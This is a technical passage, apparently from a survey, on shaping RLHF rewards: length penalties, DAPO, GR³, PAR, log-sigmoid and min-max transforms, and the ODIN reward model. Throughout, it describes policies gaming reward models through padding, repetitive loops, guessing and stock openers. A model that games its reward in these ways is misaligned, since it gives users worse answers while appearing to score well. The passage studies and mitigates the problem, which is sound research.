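| Answer | Tokens | R | Linear | Beyond a limit | Conditional | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, concise | 200 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
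| Good, long | 800 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mediocre | 400 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Poor, terse | 40 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Poor, long | 560 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The linear penalty scores the terse poor answer about 0.33 higher than the long poor one, although they are equally bad. That difference is more than twice the 0.15 gap between the long good answer and the mediocre one. The limit and the conditional penalty ignore the length of poor answers, but both rank the mediocre answer above the long good one. The discount keeps the original order and scores the two poor answers almost equally.

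### Linear charges and answers that are too short

Singhal and colleagues added a linear term to the reward in their PPO experiments:

R′ = R + (1 − length/N)σ

N is a length that PPO's outputs were not meant to exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. Each token therefore lowers the reward by σ/N. With this penalty, the reward stopped rising during training on WebGPT and Stack. Variants such as a fixed penalty past a threshold failed in similar ways, and stricter variants were generally worse.

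Training with the penalty did work on RLCD. Answers averaged 72 tokens, compared with 59 before training and 94 under ordinary PPO. The reward rose from 4.4 to 5.20, compared with 5.50 under ordinary PPO. Simulated annotators preferred the penalised policy to the ordinary one in 44% of comparisons, though they may favour longer answers.

The penalty's failure on WebGPT makes sense because most of the reward gain there had come from length, so cancelling the benefit of length left PPO with little else to improve. But the penalty also failed on Stack, where about half of the gain was unrelated to length, so this can't be the whole explanation.

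A linear length penalty can also lead a policy to cut content, because removing content lowers the penalty as much as removing the same length of padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a recommendation model that produces search queries. Short reasoning may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input, while long reasoning may be redundant or may contain a necessary inference. Under a continued fixed additive penalty, the model's reasoning disappeared before it had learned to keep its queries tied to the input.

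A length penalty can make guessing the better strategy on a hard question. For example, careful reasoning might take 800 tokens and be right 60% of the time, while a 40-token guess is right 10% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average rewards under a linear penalty are 0.6 − 800λ for reasoning and 0.1 − 40λ for guessing. Guessing earns more once λ exceeds 0.00066, slightly above the value in the table. If the penalty applies only to right answers, the threshold rises to about 0.00105. Under the discount, with the average length fixed at 400 tokens, guessing earns more only if α exceeds 3.6, about seven times the value in the table.

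Brevity is also much easier to learn than quality, because a policy can stop early on any prompt but has to discover better answers. The KL penalty only weakly discourages stopping early, since the added divergence comes mainly from one improbable end-of-text token. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried additive penalties of several strengths in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. In every case, length fell rapidly and the task reward deteriorated.

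Setting an exact target length is not a good remedy. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* points out that a model rewarded for approaching a set number of tokens can get there by repeating itself.

### Charges beyond a limit

*DAPO* (2025), the paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduced the GRPO variant of that name, uses a limit when training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An answer of n tokens incurs

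- no charge up to 16,384 tokens
- a charge of (n − 16,384) / 4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens
- a charge of 1 beyond 20,480 tokens

A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone, so its reward falls to 0.5.

DAPO's gradual length penalty was meant mainly to make training more stable. Training runs have to cut off answers at some length, and they usually penalize the unfinished answers, even when the reasoning is sound. DAPO first excluded cut-off answers from the loss, which raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. A change to the clipping rule then raised it to 38%, and the gradual length penalty raised it to 41%. The complete method reached 50%. Because DAPO added the changes one after another, the 3-point gain from the length penalty might have been different in another order.

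A limit this high doesn't prevent ordinary verbosity, since the policy could use 10,000 tokens on a simple sum without a penalty. But a low limit can cut necessary reasoning. Li and colleagues tested a method that withholds the reward from right answers above a fixed length. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a model scored 32.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO. On MATH500, a set of easier problems, the difference was only 0.7 points.

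Setting the limit is easier when the right length is known. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that transcribes scanned pages, for which the developers have reference transcriptions. If the reference has n\* characters, the penalty begins when the output exceeds 1.3n\* or n\* + 250 characters, whichever is greater. For a 1,000-character reference, it begins above 1,300 characters and reaches its maximum at 2,300. The 250-character margin keeps small differences from being penalized on nearly empty pages.

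The OCRia developers don't use an additive penalty for outputs that are too short, because it can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. The empty output presumably scores higher because it contains none of the errors that trigger their other penalties. For short outputs, they instead use a gate that multiplies the credit for correct content, which an empty output doesn't earn.

Developers can also let the strength of the penalty vary. *LEASH* (2026) presents a method that raises the penalty coefficient when answers exceed a target length that the developer must choose, and lowers it when they are shorter, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β. On two reasoning models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, the method shortened the reasoning by 60% on average while performance remained competitive.

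### Charges that apply only to right answers

A conditional length penalty applies only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives its simplest form, in which a correct answer of n tokens receives a reward of 1 − γn and an incorrect one receives 0. Here γ is a small per-token penalty, unrelated to the discount factor. Shortening an incorrect answer therefore doesn't raise its reward, but the penalty falls more heavily on hard problems, where long answers may be necessary.

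The version in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* therefore compares each answer with other right answers to the same prompt. A right answer earns

1 − α · σ((n − mean) / std)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of those answers, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

This adjustment creates a problem on easy prompts, where it pushes the policy hard to shorten answers that are already short, while applying little pressure elsewhere. If correct answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 2, four extra tokens raise the logistic term from 0.50 to 0.88. On a hard problem with a standard deviation of 3,000, the same increase takes 6,000 extra tokens.

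Li and colleagues observed this in training. At the stronger of two settings, the method scored 60.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO, but it did about as well as GRPO on the much harder AIME. In one example, the model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of faulty reasoning and gave the wrong answer, −2i.

Normalizing rewards within a group can also turn a reduced reward into a penalty. *Think Twice* (2026) reports a training run in which right answers up to the median length of the group's right answers received a reward of 1, longer right answers received 0.5, and wrong answers received 0. If six answers in a group of eight are right, three short and three long, the average reward is 0.56. The long right answers are below this average, so training makes them less probable. If only four are right, two short and two long, the average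 is 0.38, and training makes the long right answers more probable. When right answers are split evenly between short and long, training makes the long ones less probable once more than two thirds of the group is right.

*Think Twice* raises the advantage of a correct answer to zero whenever it would be negative, which keeps long correct answers from becoming less probable simply because they are long. Short correct answers still become more probable, and wrong answers still become less probable.

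Conditional penalties are harder to use with a reward model because its scores are continuous. A developer has to choose the score at which an answer counts as good, and the penalty applies abruptly once an answer crosses that threshold. This is why the long good answer ends up below the mediocre one in the example with five answers. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds in RLHF. All of them led to lower task rewards than ordinary GRPO and to answers shorter than the original model's.

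### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

A multiplicative discount avoids the threshold. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that reinforcement learning already includes one version, the discount factor γ. If γ is below 1, a reward at the end of a T-token answer is multiplied by γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.999, a 200-token answer keeps 82% of its reward and an 800-token answer keeps 45%. Nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1, and using the discount factor to penalize length remains largely unexplored.

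Li and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which replaces the reward R of an answer with

R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ the average length in its group. This is the discount in the table above. Measuring length against the group allows longer answers on prompts that need them. Dividing by the average instead of the standard deviation avoids the problem on easy prompts, because the average doesn't collapse when the answers become nearly equal in length.

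The reward must not be negative, because the penalty would then raise the reward for longer answers. For example, halving a reward of −2 gives −1. Reward models often give negative scores, so Li and colleagues first convert each score into a value between 0 and 1 by subtracting a reference answer's score and applying a logistic function to the difference.

To see how the discount acts on training, write S for the factor 1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄). The amount by which an answer's discounted reward exceeds the group's average is

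R(S − mean S) + mean S · (R − mean R) − cov(R, S)

The first term, the length signal, is multiplied by the answer's own reward. With an additive penalty, the corresponding term has the same weight for good and bad answers.

This protection works only in groups of mixed quality, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group has the same reward c, then c cancels, and the advantage is (S − mean S) divided by the standard deviation of S. Length alone would therefore determine the advantages of five equally poor answers, just as it would for five equally good ones. Only a reward of exactly zero removes this length signal. Li and colleagues exclude groups in which every answer has the maximum reward, since longer-than-average answers there would necessarily receive negative advantages, however small α is.

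They choose α in a short trial at the start of training. They take the largest value for which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length would still have a non-negative advantage in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%. This gave 0.33 for a small mathematics model. They also used 0.33 for code, and 0.00133 for the chat models.

For chat, Li and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, using a Skywork reward model and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The table shows scores on two benchmarks, with average answer length in tokens in brackets. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores come from comparing answers without correcting for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

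| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

On the 8B model, GR³ scored 2.2 points higher than plain GRPO on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers half as long. On the 4B model, plain GRPO gained 19 points on the benchmark that doesn't correct for length but lost 6 on the one that does, so much of its apparent improvement there probably came from length.

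It is surprising that so small an α (0.00133) was enough, since an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. This is probably because rewards are converted to values between 0 and 1. Two answers from the policy that lead the reference by 7 and 7.5 points get rewards of 0.9991 and 0.9994, so even a tiny discount can change which one scores higher, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the difference. Quality matters far more early in training, when the leads are smaller. This fits the GR³ runs, in which answers first grew longer and then shrank as performance levelled off.

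A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for plain GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the same model scored 41.6% instead of 42.4% but used about a third fewer tokens.

The strength still matters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues tried five values of α:

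| α | AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 |
| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 |

The model scored 30.0% before training and 39.6% after plain GRPO. A strong discount therefore prevented much of the possible gain, while values below 0.33 lengthened the answers without improving them.

Li and colleagues suggest that GR³ can beat plain GRPO because shorter answers concentrate the reward on the steps that matter. They illustrate this with two responses to a question about a figure skater who faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The GR³ response calculates that this is six full turns and 90 degrees, checks the result once, and answers east. The GRPO response reaches the same 90 degrees but expresses doubt, rederives it several times in different words, and never gives a final answer.

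### N-gram penalties

A length penalty discourages repetition only because repetition adds length. An n-gram penalty targets repetition directly, for instance by subtracting μ times the repetition-n score from the reward, where μ sets the strength. Sequence Tutor used an early, related penalty for repeated notes. An n-gram penalty would catch a verbatim loop, but it would largely miss the reworded doubts in the GRPO model's output described above.

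The penalty also lowers the reward for repetition that the user wants. Suppose a sea shanty has four verses of 24 words, each followed by the same 24-word refrain. The song has 192 words and 189 four-word runs. Each of the three later refrains repeats 21 runs from the first, so if nothing else recurs, repetition-4 is 63/189, or 0.33. An essay of the same length that pointlessly prints one 60-word paragraph twice scores 57/189, or 0.30, so the shanty would receive the larger penalty even though its repetition is appropriate.

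Code and tables have the same problem. A table of test results may have 200 rows ending in "passed with no errors", and a program may need the same few lines every time it opens a file. A policy could lower its penalty by leaving out rows or by rewording lines that ought to match.

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes part of this problem. If every shanty in a GRPO group includes its full refrains, all of them receive about the same penalty, which cancels like any other reward shift that depends only on the prompt. But if one sample shortens the refrain to "repeat chorus", it gains an advantage over the others unless the reward model lowers its score enough to offset the smaller penalty.

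Developers can exempt code blocks and tables, or penalize only extreme scores that ordinary refrains don't reach. Where a correct text exists, they can compare the output with it. The gate in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* reduces or removes the credit for content when a transcription repeats itself. Having the original page makes it much easier to tell a faulty repeat from a genuine one, but open-ended requests have no such original.

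### Cutting off loops during generation

A penalty applies only after the policy has generated the whole repetitive loop. GRPO then applies it to every token in the answer, including any sound reasoning before the loop. The loop also uses computing time and can disturb training, so some developers stop it during generation.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large open reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a rule for cutting off repetitive answers during training. Complex prompts sometimes led to extremely long, repetitive answers, whose large gradients threatened to destabilize training. The developers found simple string matching ineffective because the loops took varied forms. For example, a loop that numbers its repeats never produces the same line twice. They instead stopped generation once the model had assigned each of 3,000 consecutive tokens a probability above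 0.99.

The rule works because the model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a loop is established, as *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) also illustrates. Ordinary prose almost never produces such a long run of near-certain tokens, because more than one next word is often plausible.

The sampling method can make a loop impossible to leave. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a total probability such as 0.95 and discards the rest. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) proves that once the loop's next token reaches that threshold by itself, the sampler discards every alternative. Applying a higher temperature after this step doesn't help, because only one token is left. The loop continues as long as its tokens stay above the threshold.

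The MiniMax developers report that their rule prevented the instability and sped up generation. They used DAPO's length penalty but no KL penalty. The rule can't replace the length penalty because it doesn't catch padding or loops shorter than 3,000 tokens.

The rule could also interrupt legitimate work. If a model is copying a long data file and each token independently has a 99.9% chance of exceeding the threshold, any given stretch of 3,000 tokens has about a 5% chance of triggering the rule. A refrain or an ordinary table is far too short to trigger it. The long window therefore leaves unpenalized most of the repetition that an n-gram penalty would punish, but it also lets every real loop run for thousands of tokens before the rule triggers.

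## Bounded rewards measured against reference answers

A penalty on length or repetition works only against faults the developer has identified. Other methods limit how much reward any answer can earn, whatever its faults. Several of them also use the reference model to set the zero point of the reward. The reference model answers the same prompt as the policy, and the policy's answer earns zero reward if the two answers score the same.

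The KL penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the policy's answer. A reference score compares the scores that one reward model gives to the policy's answer and a reference answer. A padded answer in the reference model's style incurs almost no KL penalty but may score well above the reference answer. Developers can use both methods, and most of the experiments below keep a KL penalty.

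The reward needs a zero point because a Bradley-Terry score means little by itself. But an answer that scores 4 points higher than another answer to the same prompt always has a predicted 98% chance of being preferred.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues turn this predicted chance into the reward itself, in a method they call Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference model, which is the supervised model, writes M answers to each prompt. If r is the score of the policy's answer, the reward is

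r_RL = (1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref,m)

where r_ref,m is the score of the m-th reference answer. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how often a person would prefer the policy's answer to one from the reference model. The default is ten reference answers, but a single one worked about as well.

With one reference answer, the reward is 0.5 when the policy's answer ties the reference, 0.881 when it leads by 2 points and 0.998 when it leads by 6. Suppose the policy can always add one point to its score by padding. The padding raises the reward by 0.231 from a tie, by 0.072 from a lead of 2, and by only 0.0016 from a lead of 6, about 1/150 of the gain from a tie.

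Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already proposed rewarding the probability of beating a reference policy's answers. They were concerned that the KL penalty can become ineffective when people always prefer one answer to another. The Bradley-Terry model can match such a preference only with an infinite gap between the scores, and the best policy then never gives the losing answer, whatever the penalty's weight β. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so their proposed reward can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

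Fu and colleagues list β = 0.005 for their main experiments, which makes that factor e^200, too large to be a limit in practice. The benefit they observed therefore probably comes more from slower and steadier training than from the policy that training would eventually reach.

### The two design principles

PAR follows two principles that Fu and colleagues propose for any shaped reward. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

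The first principle mainly protects PPO's critic, which learns by minimising its squared error. If the critic predicts a final reward of 4 and the answer receives 12, the squared error is 64, and a few such answers can dominate an update. A poor critic then credits the wrong tokens, and the policy changes erratically. In the paper's PPO runs, the critic's loss was more stable with PAR than with the unmodified reward.

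Fu and colleagues also prove that if the reward at every token has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This bound is very loose, since it equals one million at the γ = 0.999 they used. A simpler and more useful bound is that a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, although the KL penalties add some variance to the total.

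They tested the first principle by capping the raw score, for example at 5. Lowering the cap or increasing β reduced reward hacking.

The second principle determines where the curve should be steepest. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its early leads are close to zero, where σ is steepest. Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped functions and found that versions centred on the reference score produced higher win rates than uncentred ones. One function, σ(3(x − 3)), is nearly flat at a lead of zero and steepest at a lead of 3. Although this function is bounded, the policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later, when it reached the steep part.

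### Other ways of transforming the score

The table shows how much PAR and four alternative rewards each rise when the raw score rises by one point, starting from four different leads over the reference answer. In this invented example, the reference score is 0, and scores so far have ranged from −8 to 8, with a mean μ of 0 and a standard deviation s of 3.

| Method | Reward | From −6 | From 0 | From 2 | From 6 |
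|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | r − mean(r_ref) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 0.996 | 0.380 | 0.078 | 0.0016 |
| Clipping | r, limited to between μ − s and μ + s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-max | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 0.004 | 0.231 | 0.072 | 0.0016 |

Shen, Zhang and colleagues introduced the contrastive reward in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024). Before training, they sampled up to five answers per prompt from the supervised model, then subtracted those answers' mean score from every reward for that prompt. Because the subtracted amount is the same for every answer to a prompt, the best policy doesn't change. The subtraction has no effect under GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean.

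Shen and colleagues reported that contrastive rewards gave better results than ordinary PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 and human judges preferred the new policy in 32.4% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 14.7%, with ties in the rest. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make PPO's updates less noisy, which may explain part of the gain. Some of the gain may also come from a weaker KL penalty, because Shen and colleagues multiplied the contrastive reward by λ, the running mean of the raw reward divided by that of the contrastive reward. If the raw rewards average 4 and the contrastive rewards average 0.5, λ is 8, which has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by 8.

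Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid reward from a definition of a good answer, namely one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. They wanted a policy proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The standard solution is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u/β) for a reward u, so u must be log P(good), which equals log σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two answers would beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw score multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by only 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

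For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on each prompt. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model from Google, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the reference model. It also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged. Subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid function were both necessary.

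Above the reference score, the log-sigmoid reward and PAR are nearly the same. Below it, the log-sigmoid reward keeps falling by almost one point for each point the raw score drops. Very bad answers can therefore produce large negative rewards, which the first design principle is meant to prevent. PAR, by contrast, gives the policy little incentive to turn a terrible answer into a bad one.

Clipping and min-max scaling need no reference answers. Developers were already using clipping when *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommended normalising and clipping rewards using their past mean and variance. But the limits in both methods move during training. If the policy finds a way to raise its scores, the running mean and maximum rise too, and so does the score at which further hacking stops increasing the reward. The limits are also the same for all prompts, so on an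 easy prompt with generally high scores, every answer may score above the upper clipping limit.

### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues compared all of these methods except the contrastive reward by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. They used about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons rated by a language model. They also tested three changes to the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN tries to separate length from quality, and the third adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training.

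The table shows the results after one epoch (one pass through the data). DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the answers. The length-controlled win rates are against the supervised model, and MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations scored from 0 to 10.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50.00% | 899 | 4.56 |
| PPO, unmodified reward | 0.10% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
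| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularised reward model | 0.00% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.67% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

PAR came first on both benchmarks, but min-max scaling, which needs no reference answers, was less than 4 points behind on win rate. Four methods did no better than the unmodified reward, so transforming a score does not guarantee safety. Clipping bounds the reward at any given moment but still did badly, perhaps because the bounds change over time.

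The comparison probably favors the methods that shrink the reward. The best policy depends on the ratio r/β, and Fu and colleagues list the same β for all of these runs. PAR's slope never exceeds 0.25, so its KL penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the reward as it is with the unmodified score. Min-max scaling also shrinks the reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had tried several penalty strengths and compared policies at similar distances from the reference model, which is a fairer test. Their results were also more favorable to the log-sigmoid reward than those in the table.

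### Longer training and unreliable high scores

Fu and colleagues then continued training with the three most successful methods for a second epoch. The win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed comparatively high and steady. This fits how min-max scaling and PAR calculate reward. An extra point of score always adds the same reward under min-max scaling, but under PAR it adds almost none once the policy scores far above the reference answers.

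The extra stability makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Training on an unmodified reward may produce a good policy and then make it worse, so developers have to test many checkpoints. With PAR, the win rate was high around when the reward levelled off, which developers can see on the training curve without running a benchmark.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's answers with the judge's actual win rates. The two rose together until the predicted preference reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. The relationship weakened above that level, which suggests that the reward model becomes unreliable there.

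PAR still rewards the policy for raising its raw score after it beats the reference answer. Another point of raw score adds 0.12 to the reward at a preference of 0.8, half as much as at a tie. A curve that levelled off sooner might be safer, but Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should approach its limit.

The best curve may also differ between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a reward model's scores for 100 reference-model answers to each of ten prompts. On most prompts, the scores did not rise evenly with the answers' ranks, and the unevenness varied between prompts. The same lead in points can therefore correspond to quite different positions among the reference answers. Counting wins avoids relying on the size of the lead. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) did this in image generation, where training on raw scores had made the pictures drift towards a dark style. It replaced each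 image's score with the share of other images in its group that the image outscored. This greatly reduced the drift, even with the same scoring model.

Flattening the reward at the top also discards the distinction between very good and excellent answers, which matters most for further improvement. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated how errors in different parts of the reward affect the best policy. If a reward model reverses the order of only the very best answers, the policy can perform well at a small KL divergence and collapse at a larger one. If it ranks the top 10% correctly, the win rate quickly approaches the best possible one, even when the model misjudges all the other answers. This supports limiting the reward only where the scores are unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore try to make the top scores more accurate by using detailed rubrics.

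### Where PAR helps less

PAR is more useful for preventing collapse than for improving the best result. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. A developer who tests checkpoints often and stops training before collapse may get nearly as good a policy from the unmodified reward.

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with the unmodified reward on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, using four base models. PPO on the unmodified reward collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with both rewards and did not collapse. They suspect that this model's earlier training on reasoning made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

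The benefit was smaller under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on the unmodified reward lowered the win rate from about 68% to 52%, while PAR ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, PAR reached 81% and the unmodified reward reached 84%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a critic.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably matters too. If a group consists of two answers with leads of 6 and 7 points, PAR gives them almost identical rewards, 0.9975 and 0.9991, but normalisation turns these into −1 and +1, as it would the raw scores. In larger groups PAR still changes the relative gaps, but the tiny gains at the top don't stay tiny after normalisation.

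Leaving out the division can cause the opposite problem. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on training video generators, describes group-relative training in which the sigmoid levelled off, the differences between rewards almost vanished and learning effectively stalled. The paper fixed this by using raw scores and clipping the advantages instead.

Training without a critic doesn't prevent reward hacking either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for clinical counselling with a variant of GRPO, using a reward model's raw scores as the reward. The reward kept rising, but the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a separate run on creative writing, nearly every story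 eventually contained the word "galactic".

DPO was often at least as good as PAR. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached about 74%, against PAR's 62% under GRPO. With Gemma2-9B, it had the best final win rate in the comparisons with GRPO and with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. PAR did better than DPO with Gemma2-2B under PPO. All these tests used dialogue data with stored comparisons, which suit DPO well.

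### What happens to length bias

PAR limits the reward a policy can get from length bias but does not remove the bias. Because the sigmoid is increasing, PAR scores a padded answer above a concise one whenever the reward model does.

In the earlier example, the concise, padded and looping answers had raw scores of 1, 2 and 6, and their probabilities under the reference model were 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%. If the concise answer serves as the reference answer, PAR gives them rewards of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. The table compares the best policies, with β four times smaller for PAR because its slope is 0.25 when an answer and the reference answer have equal scores.

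| | Raw score, β = 0.5 | PAR, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Padded | 11.5% | 79.5% |
| Looping | 86.1% | 1.6% |

PAR almost eliminates the looping answer, because that answer's advantage came from an extreme score, which PAR caps. A small lead is enough for the padded answer to become the usual one, because PAR is steepest in that range. A bounded reward therefore protects better against rare answers with extremely high scores than against ordinary wordiness.

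The Gemma2-2B results are consistent with this. PAR's answers were much shorter than those from the unmodified reward but still 34% longer than the supervised model's. The length-controlled win rate indicates that PAR's answers were better for reasons besides length, but it doesn't measure how much of the added text was useful.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case. The model's developers used GRPO with a reward model that compared each answer directly with a fixed anchor answer. They still had to subtract a linear penalty for the length of the final answer, because the reward model favoured longer ones.

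If a developer combines PAR with a length penalty, the penalty's effect depends on whether it is subtracted before or after the sigmoid. In Fu and colleagues' published procedure, answers over a maximum length lose points before any transformation, in every method they compare. A one-point penalty then lowers PAR's reward by 0.231 for an answer that would otherwise tie with the reference, but by only 0.004 for one that would otherwise lead it by 6 points. The penalty is therefore weakest for the highest-scoring answers, including those that score highly because of padding. Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid would preserve its full size, but the developer would then have to choose β and the penalty for a reward that can never exceed 1.

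## Removing length from the reward model

A length penalty leaves the reward model's bias in place and is meant to offset it afterwards. The developer has to choose a penalty per token, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores and on how strongly the reward model favours length. When Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. In another test, the same penalty worsened one model's ranking of chatbots and did not improve another's, which they attribute to differences in scale.

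Correcting the reward model itself could avoid this choice. A corrected model can also pick the best of several answers or label pairs for DPO.

Ideally, padding an answer would not raise its score. This is hard to train for directly, so most methods instead remove the statistical link between score and length. This works only if longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones.

### One output for length and one for quality

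Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model's final layer two outputs instead of one, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. They trained the model on a sum of three losses:

- The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the total r_Q + r_L, so the two outputs together have to predict people's choices.
- A correlation loss, |ρ(r_Q, n)| − ρ(r_L, n), compares both outputs with the number of tokens n across a batch of answers. It reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q has no correlation with it.
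- An orthogonality loss, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the weights of the two outputs towards different parts of the model's internal representation.

Setting all of W_Q to zero would satisfy the last two losses, so the researchers also normalise the weights. After training, they discard the length output r_L and use r_Q as the reward. During training, r_L accounts for the choices that length predicts, which reduces the pressure on r_Q to fit them.

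Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and trained on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. r_Q's correlation with length ended at −0.03, and its accuracy on unseen pairs was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. They then trained policies on r_Q and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, matching the two for similar average response length. GPT-4 and a panel of eight students both preferred the policies trained on r_Q, although later re-tests by other groups were less favourable.

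Although r_Q's scores have a low correlation with length, they still favor longer answers more often than people do. r_Q matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so r_Q must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. One likely reason for the remaining bias is that the correlation loss covers answers to many different prompts, whereas each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

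### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A correlation loss and a fixed penalty per token both miss this curve because they treat the bias as linear.

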